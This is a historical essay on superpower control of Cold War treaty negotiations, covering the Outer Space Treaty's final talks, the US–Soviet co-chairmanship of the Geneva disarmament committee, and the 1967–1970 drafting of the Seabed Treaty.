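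- the United Arab Republic's proposed ban on direct broadcasting by satellite until there were international rules for it

The changes that other states won required little of the superpowers. Neither had to give up a planned mission or share its technology, and the Secretary-General's only new task was to distribute reports.

### The closing talks and approval

Goldberg and Morozov settled most of the remaining questions in private. By October they had almost finished, according to van Eijk, who cites an American telegram of 21 October. Morozov had made a "strong plea" to keep the talks and the extent of their agreement confidential, and Goldberg "emphatically agreed".

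As chairman of the Outer Space Committee, Waldheim had a mostly procedural role. The superpowers decided when and where the committee's Legal Subcommittee would meet, and he made the arrangements with the other members. Van Eijk argues that this made private bargains look like UN decisions, and quotes Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, who said a few days after the Assembly's vote that the agreement had "a convenient UN cover".

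Lachs seems to have been more involved in the substance. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, Goldberg reported on 30 November that the Subcommittee, under Lachs, was working to complete the agreement and resolve several legal problems, including the definition of outer space. The treaty does not define outer space, so some of this work probably concerned the questions left for later. Van Eijk believes the text was almost final by 30 November.

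President Johnson announced the agreement on 8 December. The New York Times printed the treaty the next morning, four days before the UN Secretariat received a copy. The First Committee received the text on 15 December and, according to Dembling and Arons, approved it unanimously on 17 December. Van Eijk dates the approval to 16 December, but Goldberg's speech to the committee is dated 17 December. The full Assembly approved the treaty on 19 December. Governments outside the negotiations therefore had only a few days to study the official text and, in practice, no chance to change it.

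The treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967, and sixty states signed that day. The US Senate gave its consent on 25 April with no votes against. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet approved the treaty on 18 May.

### Were newly independent states shut out?

Space lawyers often describe their field as unusually inclusive, partly because the Outer Space Committee worked by consensus. Van Eijk disputes this description, arguing that the superpowers and their allies kept newly independent states from having much influence over who joined the committee, how it worked and what it wrote.

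Membership and attendance are well documented. Chad, Morocco and Sierra Leone joined the committee in 1961 after secret bargaining among the major powers, and it did not expand again until 1974. Dembling and Arons state that all 28 members of the Legal Subcommittee were present in 1966, but the United Nations attendance lists show only 22 on 4 August and 24 on 16 September. Chad, Morocco and Sierra Leone are missing from both lists. Their absence could not delay a decision, because under the committee's form of consensus the chairman treated a decision as agreed if he heard no objection.

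Van Eijk attributes such absences to practical obstacles. The superpowers called meetings at short notice and moved them between New York and Geneva, which was hard on small delegations. In May 1966, the State Department listed only three full-time staff at Chad's embassy in Washington. Racial discrimination by American landlords also made it difficult for African embassies to house more people, though Van Eijk does not claim that American officials deliberately exploited this discrimination. These obstacles make the absences easier to understand, but they do not prove why a particular delegation missed the 1966 meetings.

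The argument is less convincing for drafting. India and the United Arab Republic took part throughout, and both helped to put the benefits clause in Article I. Wealthy American allies also lost disputes, as Japan did over advance notice and Britain over international organisations. Britain, Canada and Australia usually heard of American plans before other countries, but in June 1966 even they were annoyed that Washington had proposed its treaty without consulting them. At this stage, having no major space programme seems to have mattered at least as much as being newly independent.

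Some of the pressure to keep quiet came from other small states. In July 1966 India's delegate, Krishna Rao, brought a complete draft treaty to the talks. Lebanon's delegate persuaded him not to submit it, for fear of upsetting cooperation between the superpowers. Historians have not found the text.

Countries without a seat on the committee had even less influence. President William Tubman of Liberia proposed that for perhaps five years states conduct no experiment in space without prior international approval. His address is dated 8 December, the day Johnson announced the treaty was finished.

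## How two permanent co-chairmen ran the Geneva disarmament committee

The American and Soviet representatives were permanent co-chairmen of the Geneva disarmament committee, which took up the Seabed Treaty and the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD). Their governments therefore managed the committee that examined the drafts they had written. The Outer Space Treaty was negotiated in other bodies, chaired by an Austrian diplomat and a Polish lawyer.

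### Eighteen members, chosen by two

The committee's smaller predecessor, the Ten-Nation Committee, had five members from each Cold War alliance. France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union launched it in 1959, and it held 48 sessions between March and June 1960, according to the State Department's *Official Report of the U.S. Delegation*. It then broke up, and general disarmament talks stopped for almost two years.

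In 1961 the General Assembly, on India's initiative, urged the two superpowers to agree on a new negotiating body. On 13 December they proposed a joint resolution that kept the original ten members and added eight countries outside the alliances. The First Committee adopted it by acclamation that evening (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1218th Meeting*, 1961), and the full Assembly approved it a week later.

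| Joined | United States, its allies and partners | Soviet Union, its allies and partners | Others | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Britain, Canada, France, Italy, United States | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania, Soviet Union | Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden, United Arab Republic | 18 |
| 1969 | Japan, Netherlands | Hungary, Mongolia | Argentina, Morocco, Pakistan, Yugoslavia | 26 |
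| 1975 | West Germany | East Germany | Iran, Peru, Zaire | 31 |

France never took its seat, so seventeen states attended at first. Nigeria's delegate hoped that his country could act as an impartial observer and keep the two camps from clashing. Argentina's delegate welcomed the committee but resented the way the superpowers had chosen its members. Argentina had never asked to join, but during the bargaining UN documents had named it and other countries as possible members, and their names had then disappeared from the list.

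The committee worked for the United Nations but was not a UN organ. The United States and the Soviet Union had picked its members, and the General Assembly had only endorsed their choice. The UN provided the staff and the meeting rooms in Geneva, and the Secretary-General sent a representative. The committee reported to the Assembly and to the UN Disarmament Commission but adopted its own rules. Peru's delegate argued that the committee's members were agents of the Assembly, acting under its mandate. In practice, the Assembly requested or urged the committee to take up a subject and then waited for a report.

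### Fifteen minutes of procedure

The committee first met on 14 March 1962. Its members adopted the rules in a fifteen-minute private session, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the First Meeting* (1962). The American and Soviet delegations had written the rules together, leaving the others to decide only the time of day for meetings. Nigeria proposed meeting from ten to one.

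Under the rules, a different country presided over the meeting each day, in English alphabetical order, while the American and Soviet representatives managed the committee as permanent co-chairmen. The rules described the co-chairmen's task as consulting each other, the next day's chairman and other delegations "as desirable" to help the work along, and did not mention drafting treaties.

Nobody at the meeting explained why the United States and the Soviet Union should be permanent co-chairmen, and the non-aligned states hardly resisted. India's delegate, Krishna Menon, would have been content to leave the whole chairmanship to the superpowers. Mahmoud Fawzi of the United Arab Republic found the arrangement "lacking in some ways" but did not press the point.

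The co-chairmen were soon doing more than the rules described, partly because the committee asked them to draft as well as manage. Within five weeks they had produced the draft preamble it requested for a treaty on general disarmament, and they then started on the treaty's first part. They also signed the letter that sent the committee's first report to the UN (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference*, 1962).

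### From a private text to the General Assembly

By the time of the seabed talks, the co-chairmen had a settled routine. They agreed on a text in private, cleared it with their allies and submitted it to the committee. The other members then commented in formal meetings of the whole committee. The co-chairmen revised the text and sent it to the UN General Assembly.

The revised seabed draft of April 1970 is a well-documented example of how the co-chairmen worked. American diplomats gave their Soviet counterparts proposed changes during the General Assembly's session in autumn 1969 and explained them further in Geneva in February. On 13 April the Soviet co-chairman handed over a new text that included nearly all of them.

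Washington consulted its allies next. *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970), sent on 14 April after the Pentagon and the White House had cleared it, instructed the American mission to NATO to circulate the text. The mission was to obtain the allies' agreement at a special meeting on 21 April, or at the regular meeting on 22 April at the latest, so the co-chairmen could table the draft on 23 April. American embassies were to take the text to foreign ministries in NATO capitals, and the delegation in Geneva was to brief the committee's Western members and Japan.

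The allies therefore had about a week to respond. The State Department expected few objections because NATO governments had already discussed most of the changes in the autumn. If an ally had objected on 22 April, American diplomats would have had one day to reopen the text with the Soviet delegation, so the timetable made it much easier for allies to approve the text than to amend it.

The new text incorporated amendments from Argentina, Canada and Mexico, but under these instructions only Canada of the three was due to see it in advance, as a NATO member. American diplomats may have spoken to Argentina and Mexico informally.

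The co-chairmen tabled the draft on schedule and coordinated their speeches, which they could use to reassure a member without changing the text. When the United Arab Republic raised a difficulty, the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, planned to address it in a statement about the treaty's verification article. The State Department accepted his wording but did not want to repeat it, so it gave the American delegate a parallel statement that the article did not limit any state's right to go directly to the UN Security Council.

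The first joint seabed draft, six months earlier, shows how the later stages worked. The co-chairmen tabled it on 7 October 1969. Canada submitted a working paper on verification the next day, and Sweden proposed an additional article on 16 October. On 30 October, the last day of the session, the co-chairmen produced a revision with "those amendments on which the co-chairmen had reached agreement" (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1969). So an amendment needed the support of both superpowers, however many other members wanted it.

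The committee then attached the revised draft to its annual report to the Assembly. The 1962 and 1969 reports list both English and Russian as original languages, which suggests that the co-chairmen's delegations wrote them.

The superpowers produced two better-known treaties in much the same way. They tabled identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 and a joint draft in 1968. Johnson (2013), in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, argues that this kept the negotiations under their overall control, although other members pushed for the treaty's commitment to disarmament and its right to peaceful nuclear technology. Britain tabled a draft ban on biological weapons in July 1969, but the final convention, which Johnson calls a "bilaterally managed treaty in multilateral clothing", developed from identical American and Soviet drafts of 1971.

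### What the co-chairmen controlled

The committee adopted its agenda in August 1968 on the co-chairmen's recommendation and was still using it eight years later, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976). The agenda's headings reflected the co-chairmen's interests. The seabed appeared under "Other collateral measures", which left open whether a treaty should ban only nuclear weapons there, as the United States wanted, or all military activity, as the Soviet Union wanted. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, explained this to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, in March 1969 in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Smith, 1969). He added that both superpowers wanted to negotiate the subject in Geneva rather than in the UN's seabed committee, which had 42 members.

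Any delegation could raise any disarmament question at any meeting, so the co-chairmen could not keep a subject out of debate. A paper attached to Smith's memorandum warned that if the American delegation stayed silent about a complete ban on nuclear tests, other members would certainly ask pointed questions. But the committee could not seriously negotiate on nuclear weapons unless the two governments that had most of them took part.

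Because the co-chairmen controlled the text, they also controlled the timing. Members could discuss the seabed all summer, but they had no agreed draft to amend until the co-chairmen produced one. That draft then became the basis for the committee's work. When the committee set up a working group on ENMOD in 1976, it asked the group to consider "any modifications that any delegation may propose to the identical texts".

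The General Assembly was harder for the superpowers to manage, and the prospect of a vote there gave them a reason to accept changes that they could have ignored in Geneva. At its 1969 session, the Assembly sent the seabed draft back to Geneva. The April 1970 text included amendments from Argentina, Canada and Mexico that had all begun as working papers at that session. The State Department told its allies that it hoped the new version would be "broadly acceptable".

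Waldheim and Lachs chaired the space talks, but this made only a limited difference because the superpowers settled the hardest points in private there too. The two negotiations differed more clearly in who revised the text. In the space talks a working group accepted the articles one at a time, whereas for the seabed treaty the co-chairmen collected the other members' suggestions and decided between themselves which to adopt.

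### Complaints and answers

Nepal, which was not a member of the Geneva committee, made one of the bluntest complaints. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1694th Meeting* (1969), its delegate, Khatri, said that the co-chairmen's private talks had reduced the other members to "passive onlookers". He said the Geneva committee had spent nine months waiting during the non-proliferation talks, and had then had nothing to do for four months while it waited for a seabed text. He pointed out that states had negotiated the Antarctic, outer space and Latin American treaties in other forums.

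The charge of idleness was exaggerated. During the summer of 1969, Britain introduced its biological weapons draft, twelve members proposed a declaration against chemical and biological warfare, and Brazil submitted a paper on how to verify a seabed treaty. But none of this produced an agreed treaty that year, so Khatri was right that the members had been waiting for the superpowers.

He also wondered whether the co-chairmen were using the seabed to draw attention away from nuclear disarmament. The American planning papers lend this some support. One argument for continuing to endorse a complete test ban in public was that a low-key statement would probably not lead to negotiations, and that "we can work to focus attention on other arms control issues". This shows that officials saw how the choice of topics could protect a weapons programme, but it was one item in a list of arguments for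 and against, so it does not prove that Washington chose the seabed as a distraction.

Khatri called private bilateral talks between the superpowers "the only realistic approach" and suggested that the committee suspend its sessions while they continued. The UN Disarmament Commission could meet in the meantime, with a place for countries that had no seat in Geneva.

In 1976 Nigeria, a member of the committee from the beginning, proposed a programme of negotiations with fixed priorities and a schedule, starting with a nuclear test ban and chemical weapons. It also wanted to revise the 1968 agenda and let governments outside the committee submit proposals. These changes would have weakened the co-chairmen's control over what the committee did and when, but the summary of Nigeria's proposals in the committee's report does not mention abolishing their post.

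The American delegation replied that the committee would achieve more by taking up questions that were ready for action than by setting timetables and priorities. Britain added that reorganisation could not replace substantive work. The Soviet delegation pointed to results, calling the first half of the 1970s the most productive period since the war.

These were reasonable arguments for starting with what could be agreed. An arms treaty without both superpowers would have achieved little, and a text they had written together at least had their support. But Nigeria was complaining about who decided which questions were ready for negotiation, and on nuclear testing that was largely up to the governments doing most of the tests.

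The committee changed some of its procedures in 1976. It had the UN Secretariat draft its annual report and gave members at least two weeks to examine the draft before the session closed. The chair of the new ENMOD working group rotated at every meeting.

American negotiators also came to see a disadvantage in presenting other states with a finished text. In July 1977, seven months after the Assembly's divided vote on ENMOD, Adrian Fisher proposed in bilateral talks on chemical weapons that the two governments agree only on "key elements" of a treaty. Other states would then have "an opportunity to play a concrete role" in writing it, according to an editorial note by the US State Department. Fisher wanted to win broad acceptance for the convention. The Soviet negotiator said the idea deserved careful study.

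### Enlargement and abolition

The co-chairmen had also controlled the committee's growth. In 1969 they negotiated a list of new members that would preserve the balance between regions and alliances while keeping the committee "a small and effective negotiating body". They discussed the enlargement informally with the committee in May. Japan and Mongolia took their seats on 3 July, four weeks before the members gave their views in a formal meeting, and the other six followed on 7 August. The committee took the name Conference of the Committee on Disarmament later that month.

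Both enlargements added equal numbers of American and Soviet partners, and in 1975 the two German states joined at the same time. Other countries' share of the seats rose from eight of eighteen to fifteen of thirty-one, but the larger committee kept the same co-chairmen.

The General Assembly ended the arrangement in 1978, at its first special session on disarmament. A new Committee on Disarmament replaced the old one, with the five nuclear powers and 35 other states as members, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The members included France, which had left its seat on the old committee empty since 1962, and China, which had criticised the superpowers' control of that committee.

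Under the United Nations' published terms, the new committee set its own agenda, taking account of the Assembly's recommendations and proposals from the committee's members. Its chair rotated every month among all the members, so the superpowers no longer held it permanently. In the spring of 1980, it passed from Canada to China and then to Cuba (Committee on Disarmament, 1980). A working draft from the special session also provided for decisions by consensus, which let either superpower continue to block a text (United Nations, 1978).

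## The seabed, 1967–1970: separating weapons from the ownership of resources

The Seabed Treaty began as part of a much larger proposal. In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the General Assembly to consider both the military use of the ocean floor and the ownership of its minerals. By March 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union had taken the weapons question to Geneva. A UN committee in New York kept the question of resources, which states did not settle until a 1982 convention.

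### What Pardo proposed

Pardo wanted a treaty that would reserve the seabed beyond national jurisdiction for peaceful purposes and create an international agency to control it as a trustee for all countries. He regarded the area as the common heritage of mankind, meaning that it belongs to no state and should be managed for everyone's benefit. When he introduced his proposal on 1 November 1967, he quoted a July resolution from a conference of lawyers and judges that had already applied the phrase to the high seas, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967).

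Pardo's legal worry was the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf. It gave a coastal state rights over the nearby seabed to a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, as far down as anyone could exploit its resources. A state's share could therefore grow as technology improved. Shigeru Oda, a Japanese law professor, read the definition as covering the entire ocean floor, with boundaries midway between opposite coasts. Pardo pointed out that on this reading, governments that held small islands such as Guam and Easter Island would acquire millions of square miles.

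He also thought the deep ocean floor would soon be worth owning. Much of the Pacific floor is covered with manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo cited an estimate that the copper in them would last 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. He thought large-scale mining might be possible within a decade, which proved far too optimistic.

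Pardo described devices that could track missile submarines, missile defences on undersea mountain ranges and nuclear missiles that moved near the sea floor. He argued that a state that installed such equipment would want to protect it by keeping others away, and would probably claim control of the surrounding water. An arms race on the seabed would therefore become a race for territory, which Pardo compared to the colonial scramble for Africa and Asia.

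Pardo said states had already reserved outer space for peaceful purposes and could do the same for the ocean floor. This overstated the precedent, because the Outer Space Treaty reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. The seabed was also harder to deal with because coastal states already had legal rights to part of it.

### What other governments wanted

Some American politicians were suspicious of the proposal. One member of the House asked who had put Malta up to it, whether Malta was a sounding board for the British, and "why the rush?" Pardo replied that Malta had acted without advice from any other country. Other Americans shared Pardo's concern, including Senator Claiborne Pell, who introduced proposals on the subject in the Senate that autumn, as he later recalled in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1774th Meeting* (1970).

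Coastal states had the most to lose from an early decision about where national jurisdiction ended. Peru and Chile had declared in 1952 that their jurisdiction extended 200 miles offshore, and they defended this limit in the 1967 debate. Pardo warned poorer coastal countries that it was an "utter illusion" to expect to gain from dividing up the ocean floor. He doubted that advanced countries would leave rich deposits alone just because they lay under the theoretical jurisdiction of a state that could not mine them.

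Landlocked countries had the opposite interest, since every extension of coastal jurisdiction reduced the area they might share. Mineral exporters had a different reason to want international control. Pardo told them that unrestricted mining of nodules would hold down their export prices.

The United States was sympathetic but offered limited support. Arthur Goldberg, who had negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, said that the deep ocean floor should remain "the legacy of all human beings" and be open to every state without discrimination (United Nations, *1639th Plenary Meeting*, 1967). He did not endorse an international agency, and equal access would have been most useful to the few countries able to work at such depths. Goldberg also wanted decisions made by consensus, as in the Outer Space Committee, which would let either superpower block a proposal.

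Earlier that year the Soviet Union had proposed that a working group of the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, a scientific body, draft one convention on research and another on seabed minerals. The commission agreed only to study legal questions about research. Soviet diplomats went further than the Americans on weapons and called for a ban on all military uses of the seabed beyond territorial waters.

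### How the subject was split

The Assembly's first resolution, in December 1967, avoided most of these disagreements. An open working group wrote it, and a delegate who took part said that the compromise had been very difficult to reach and did not fully reflect everyone's views, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1543rd Meeting* (1967). The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Examination of the question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes*, set up an ad hoc committee of 35 states to study the "scientific, technical, economic, legal and other aspects" of the subject, with military aspects falling under "other". It did not call for a treaty or an agency.

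The Assembly adopted the resolution by 99 votes to none. Paraguay and Nepal voted for it but complained that the committee had no landlocked developing countries. Its only landlocked members were Austria and Czechoslovakia, and the same was true of the 42-member committee that replaced it a year later.

In March 1968 the ad hoc committee divided the work further, giving economic and legal questions to two working groups and keeping the rest, including military questions, for its own meetings. It did not discuss the military questions until its last session, in Rio de Janeiro that August, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Study the Peaceful Uses* (1968).

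By then the American government had already taken the weapons question to the Geneva disarmament committee. On 16 July President Johnson asked that committee to work on an agreement against placing weapons of mass destruction on the seabed. The American delegate repeated the proposal to the ad hoc committee on 23 August, during its Rio session. The Geneva committee put the subject on its agenda that month, four months before the Assembly decided what its own permanent committee should do.

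According to the planning papers that Smith sent to Kissinger in March 1969, American officials thought Geneva was the forum that best served American interests. They believed that failing to act there would "allow the UN Seabeds Committee to seize control of the issue" on less favourable terms. A dispute in New York over weapons might also make it harder for the United States to get the legal principles it wanted for the seabed.

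In New York, splitting the subject also let the United States support peaceful use of the seabed without accepting complete demilitarisation. Its delegate had told the ad hoc committee that "peaceful purposes" did not rule out military activities in general, and that any specific limits would need a detailed arms control agreement. In Geneva, where the United States was co-chair, its diplomats could then try to restrict that agreement to weapons of mass destruction.

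Soviet officials, who also preferred Geneva, told the Americans that the seabed could be the next subject of serious negotiations between them. The Soviets had less reason than the Americans to fear the majority in New York, since many non-nuclear states shared their aim of excluding all military activity from the seabed. But in Geneva they could negotiate directly with the only other government whose consent they really needed.

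The UN General Assembly resisted a complete transfer of military questions to the Geneva committee. FAS states that these questions were referred there, but the Assembly's resolution of 21 December 1968 is less clear-cut. In it, the Assembly told its new permanent body, usually called the Seabed Committee, to keep studying how to reserve the ocean floor for peaceful purposes, "taking into account" the disarmament negotiations. This wording looks like a compromise with governments that wanted to keep military and resource questions together. The resolution passed with 112 votes in favour, and the Soviet Union abstained.

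Pardo and others continued to treat weapons and resources as a single subject. Just before the Assembly's vote in 1967, he called for a treaty that would prevent an arms race on the ocean floor and let every country benefit from its resources. In November 1969 Brazil, which sat on both committees, brought the weapons draft into the Assembly's debate on resources. Its delegate complained that delegations in New York had received the superpowers' draft but not Brazil's two working papers, on verification and on settling disputes, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1676th Meeting* (1969).

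The December 1968 decisions kept little of Pardo's proposed agency. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to study "appropriate international machinery" for the seabed, to be set up "in due time". The United States proposed a decade of ocean exploration instead, in which richer countries might help poorer ones map their continental shelves. Several delegations on the ad hoc committee wanted to make clear that research gave nobody a right to the minerals.

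### The resource negotiations, 1969–1982

In November 1969, Japan's delegate regretted that the Seabed Committee had still not agreed on legal principles. Malta then proposed asking governments whether they wanted a conference to define the area beyond national jurisdiction, because the 1958 definition was too imprecise. After other countries amended the proposal, the First Committee approved it by 58 to 13, with 40 abstentions.

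On 15 December the Assembly adopted what became known as the moratorium resolution. It declared that states and companies were not to exploit the resources of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and that nobody was to recognise any claim to that seabed, until there was an international regime for it. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes* (1969). Both superpowers voted against it. The next day the Assembly voted 116 to none, with 4 abstentions, to return their joint draft of the weapons treaty to Geneva for more work.

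The moratorium had little practical force because it was not binding and few companies were ready to mine the deep ocean. It also gave governments a reason to extend their jurisdiction, since the ban applied only beyond national jurisdiction and governments had not agreed where that ended.

The Declaration of Principles of 17 December 1970 had much wider support, and no state voted against it. It declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources were the common heritage of mankind, closed the area to national claims and called for a treaty to govern it. But the UN General Assembly (1970) acknowledged in the preamble that the area's precise limits were "yet to be determined". The Assembly had approved the weapons treaty ten days earlier.

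The Assembly also decided to hold a conference on the whole law of the sea, which opened in 1973. Its agenda included fishing, pollution, research and navigation as well as minerals. In *The structure and effects of the decision process in the Seabed Committee*, Miles (1977), who attended several of the conference's sessions, called it "a major error" to negotiate all of this at once. He argued that coastal states had effectively captured the Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, at the expense of its landlocked members.

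Weapons also came up at the conference. In April 1976 it debated the peaceful uses of ocean space, according to the United Nations' *67th Plenary meeting* (1976). A year later, the chairman of the committee responsible for the deep seabed was still asking how states should organise mining there.

Miles thought the conference would probably fail, but it produced a convention in December 1982. Coastal states gained economic rights out to 200 miles and, in some places, control of the continental shelf to 350 miles or more. A new International Seabed Authority was to manage the rest of the ocean floor as common heritage. The convention entered into force in 1994, after a further agreement changed its mining rules.

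### What the split gained and what it cost

The weapons negotiations were faster. The Assembly approved the treaty about 21 months after the first Soviet draft of March 1969. From Pardo's proposal, the weapons treaty took a little over three years and the convention took more than fifteen.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the split, because the resource negotiations grew to include the whole law of the sea. A treaty limited to weapons and minerals might have taken much less time. The Declaration of Principles is better evidence that the split saved time. In December 1970 states still could not say where the common heritage began, and a combined treaty would have had to settle this to decide which minerals the agency controlled. The weapons treaty needed a boundary only for its own purposes, so its drafters could adopt a 12-mile zone and state that it did not affect anyone's maritime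 claims.

Even a 12-mile limit in the treaty was difficult for the Americans to accept. In 1969 the United States recognised territorial seas of only three miles, but it was discussing a worldwide limit of 12 miles with Moscow. In return it wanted free passage through more than 100 straits that wider territorial seas would enclose. Some officials argued that accepting 12 miles in an arms treaty would give away "one of the few things which we have to concede". Others replied that governments would treat the arms treaty's limit separately from the limit on territorial seas. The second group was closer to right, since the 1982 convention combined a 12-mile territorial sea with a right of passage through straits.

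It is harder to show that the split deprived developing countries of their leverage. Many of them wanted a stronger weapons ban than the United States did, so refusing to support a treaty until they were promised a share of the minerals would have held up something they favoured. The superpowers also cared a great deal about naval passage and limits on coastal claims. Both issues stayed in the law-of-the-sea negotiations, where developing countries had the votes to bargain over them.

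Most of these countries did lose a say in the weapons treaty. When the negotiations began in March 1969, 27 of the Seabed Committee's 42 members had no seat in Geneva, including Malta, Chile and Peru. Peru and El Salvador, the only two states that voted against the finished treaty, were both among those 27. Their objections probably had more to do with their maritime claims than with the choice of committee, but they had no seat in the body that drew the 12-mile line.

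The uncertainty over maritime boundaries dated from the 1958 convention, but separating weapons from the ownership of resources removed one reason to resolve it quickly. Coastal states used the following years to win acceptance of wider claims. The 200-mile zones recognised in 1982 cover more than a third of the world's ocean and include most of its known offshore oil and gas. Peru and Chile had therefore judged their interests better than Pardo had. Landlocked countries were left to share a smaller area whose main known resource was nodules that nobody was yet mining commercially.

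## The seabed, 1969–1970: from rival drafts to the fourth joint text

The Soviet Union submitted a draft seabed treaty on 18 March 1969, the day the Geneva disarmament committee reopened for the year, and the United States submitted its own on 22 May. The drafts differed on which weapons to ban, how far from the coast the ban should begin and how states could check on one another. By October the two governments had settled these differences in a joint draft. They revised it three times over the next eleven months to win the support of other countries.

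### The two drafts

The Soviet draft had five short articles, which the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament reproduced in its report for 1969. Article 1 banned all military use of the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal band. The ban covered weapons of mass destruction, and also bases, fortifications and any other object "of a military nature". Article 2 opened every installation on the seabed to representatives of other parties on a reciprocal basis.

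Most members of the committee wanted a ban this broad, as Sweden's delegate later reminded them. American officials worried that the Soviet text would become the basis for negotiation simply because it was the only one available. The State Department's *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1969), sent on 13 May, told diplomats to consult the allies at once, because the committee would recess on 23 May and a draft could be tabled no later than 22 May. The United States tabled its draft on 22 May.

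Adrian Fisher presented the American draft, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1969). The draft prohibited fixed nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, along with fixed platforms for launching them, more than three miles from any coast. A launching platform would violate the treaty even if it had no missile in it. Fisher said this answered a concern Poland had raised.

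The Soviet ban therefore covered more kinds of weapons, while the American ban covered more of the seabed. Fisher said that a limit of three miles instead of 12 would add about 2 million square miles to the protected area. He argued that governments might be especially tempted to put nuclear weapons in this added area because it was so close to shore.

The telegram gave the allies some reasons that Fisher did not mention. A three-mile band would leave enough room for research and development. The wording also allowed NATO to put weapons in a member's territorial waters if that member agreed, although American diplomats were to confirm this only if asked. The draft banned only "fixed" weapons, which kept open the option of weapons that could move along the bottom.

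Some officials doubted that these terms would last. In *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, written in April, the two National Security Council staff members had advised Henry Kissinger that the United States would almost certainly have to compromise, whatever position it took first. They expected Washington to give up the word "fixed" if the Soviet Union dropped the ban on other military activities. The two governments made almost exactly this exchange five months later.

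### Submarine detection and the lunar inspection rule

The United States could not accept full demilitarisation because its navy used lines of microphones on the ocean floor to find Soviet submarines. The Soviet draft would have outlawed these systems, which the American government regarded as essential to its defence, according to FAS. Because submarines move through the water above the seabed, a complete ban would have left each side's missile submarines in place while removing one of the main means of tracking them.

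In public, Fisher put the case more generally, telling the committee that navies had used the sea for attack and defence since almost the beginning of history and that total demilitarisation of the seabed was therefore "scarcely practical or attainable". The telegram to the allies gave a more direct assurance that the American draft would not affect surveillance or missile submarines.

In the dispute over inspection, the two governments reversed the positions they had taken about the Moon. In the space talks of 1966, the United States wanted lunar stations open to visitors at all times, while the Soviet Union insisted on reciprocity. In 1969 the Soviet delegation copied the resulting lunar rule into its seabed draft, and the American delegation opposed it.

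Fisher had legal and practical objections to a right to enter any seabed installation. No state could claim any part of the Moon, but coastal states already claimed rights over large areas of the seabed, and scientists and companies were beginning to work there. Such a right would raise difficult questions about whose permission an inspector needed. Entry at great depth would also be dangerous because of the water pressure. An inspector might need equipment designed for that one installation, and a single visit could be expensive and take long preparation.

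Under the American draft, parties would instead observe one another's activities from outside and consult about anything suspicious. Fisher argued that this would be enough because a government would break the treaty only to install many weapons, and other navies would notice the work. They could then look for hatches through which a missile might be launched, communications equipment, an airlock for a crew, or large parts that could be detached for maintenance.

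His point about depth was reasonable, since very few countries could reach the deep ocean floor in 1969. But the American government also wanted to keep its military installations on the seabed secret. Keeny and Halperin noted that the armed forces did not want to give the Soviet Union the right to examine them. Even if the treaty allowed listening equipment, a right of entry to every installation would have exposed it. Keeny and Halperin also thought Moscow would almost certainly agree to drop inspection, so Washington did not expect the Soviet delegation to fight for Article 2.

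### How the superpowers reached the joint draft

On 19 August the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, privately gave the American delegation a new draft that banned only weapons of mass destruction. In return, the Soviet Union wanted the United States to accept the 12-mile limit.

In *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, Smith (1969), who headed the arms control agency, urged the American government to respond quickly. He thought the Soviet government had given up "a strong propaganda advantage" by abandoning full demilitarisation and might return to that position if Washington delayed. The committee had been due to recess in late August but was staying in session to wait for the American answer. Smith added that the committee needed to show results, or the "impatient and excluded majority" in the United Nations might challenge a forum that the superpowers controlled.

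That concern may have influenced Moscow too. *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State* (1969), sent to NATO on 11 September, interpreted the Soviet move as support for the Geneva committee. It also suggested that Moscow wanted to show it was serious about its promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate on disarmament. Roshchin made the second point himself when he presented the joint draft. Both explanations are plausible, but neither rests on internal Soviet documents.

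The United States was almost alone in wanting a width of three miles. According to Smith, most of its allies and most committee members strongly preferred 12 miles, and its proposal looked impossible to negotiate. The Defense Department was worried about the talks on passage through straits, and Smith responded that both sides' drafts contained sweeping disclaimers about maritime claims. By 11 September the American government had accepted 12 miles.

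The September telegram attached conditions to two other concessions. The United States would drop the word "fixed" if both governments put on record that a submarine resting on or anchored to the seabed counted as a ship and did not violate the treaty. Vehicles that could travel only along the ocean floor would be banned, but American diplomats were to say so only if asked. The United States would also accept a "right to verify", the phrase Moscow wanted in place of "right to observe", if this right did not allow anyone to enter an installation or require anyone to disclose lawful activities.

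When the two governments tabled the joint draft on 7 October, James Leonard, the American co-chairman, explained its scope for the record, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969). He said it banned nuclear mines anchored to the seabed and installations designed for nuclear weapons, even if those installations could also fire conventional ones. He said it did not restrict submarines, ordinary research stations or peaceful nuclear explosions.

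| | Soviet draft, 18 March | US draft, 22 May | Joint draft, 7 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | All weapons and military installations | Fixed weapons of mass destruction and their launchers | Weapons of mass destruction and facilities designed for them |
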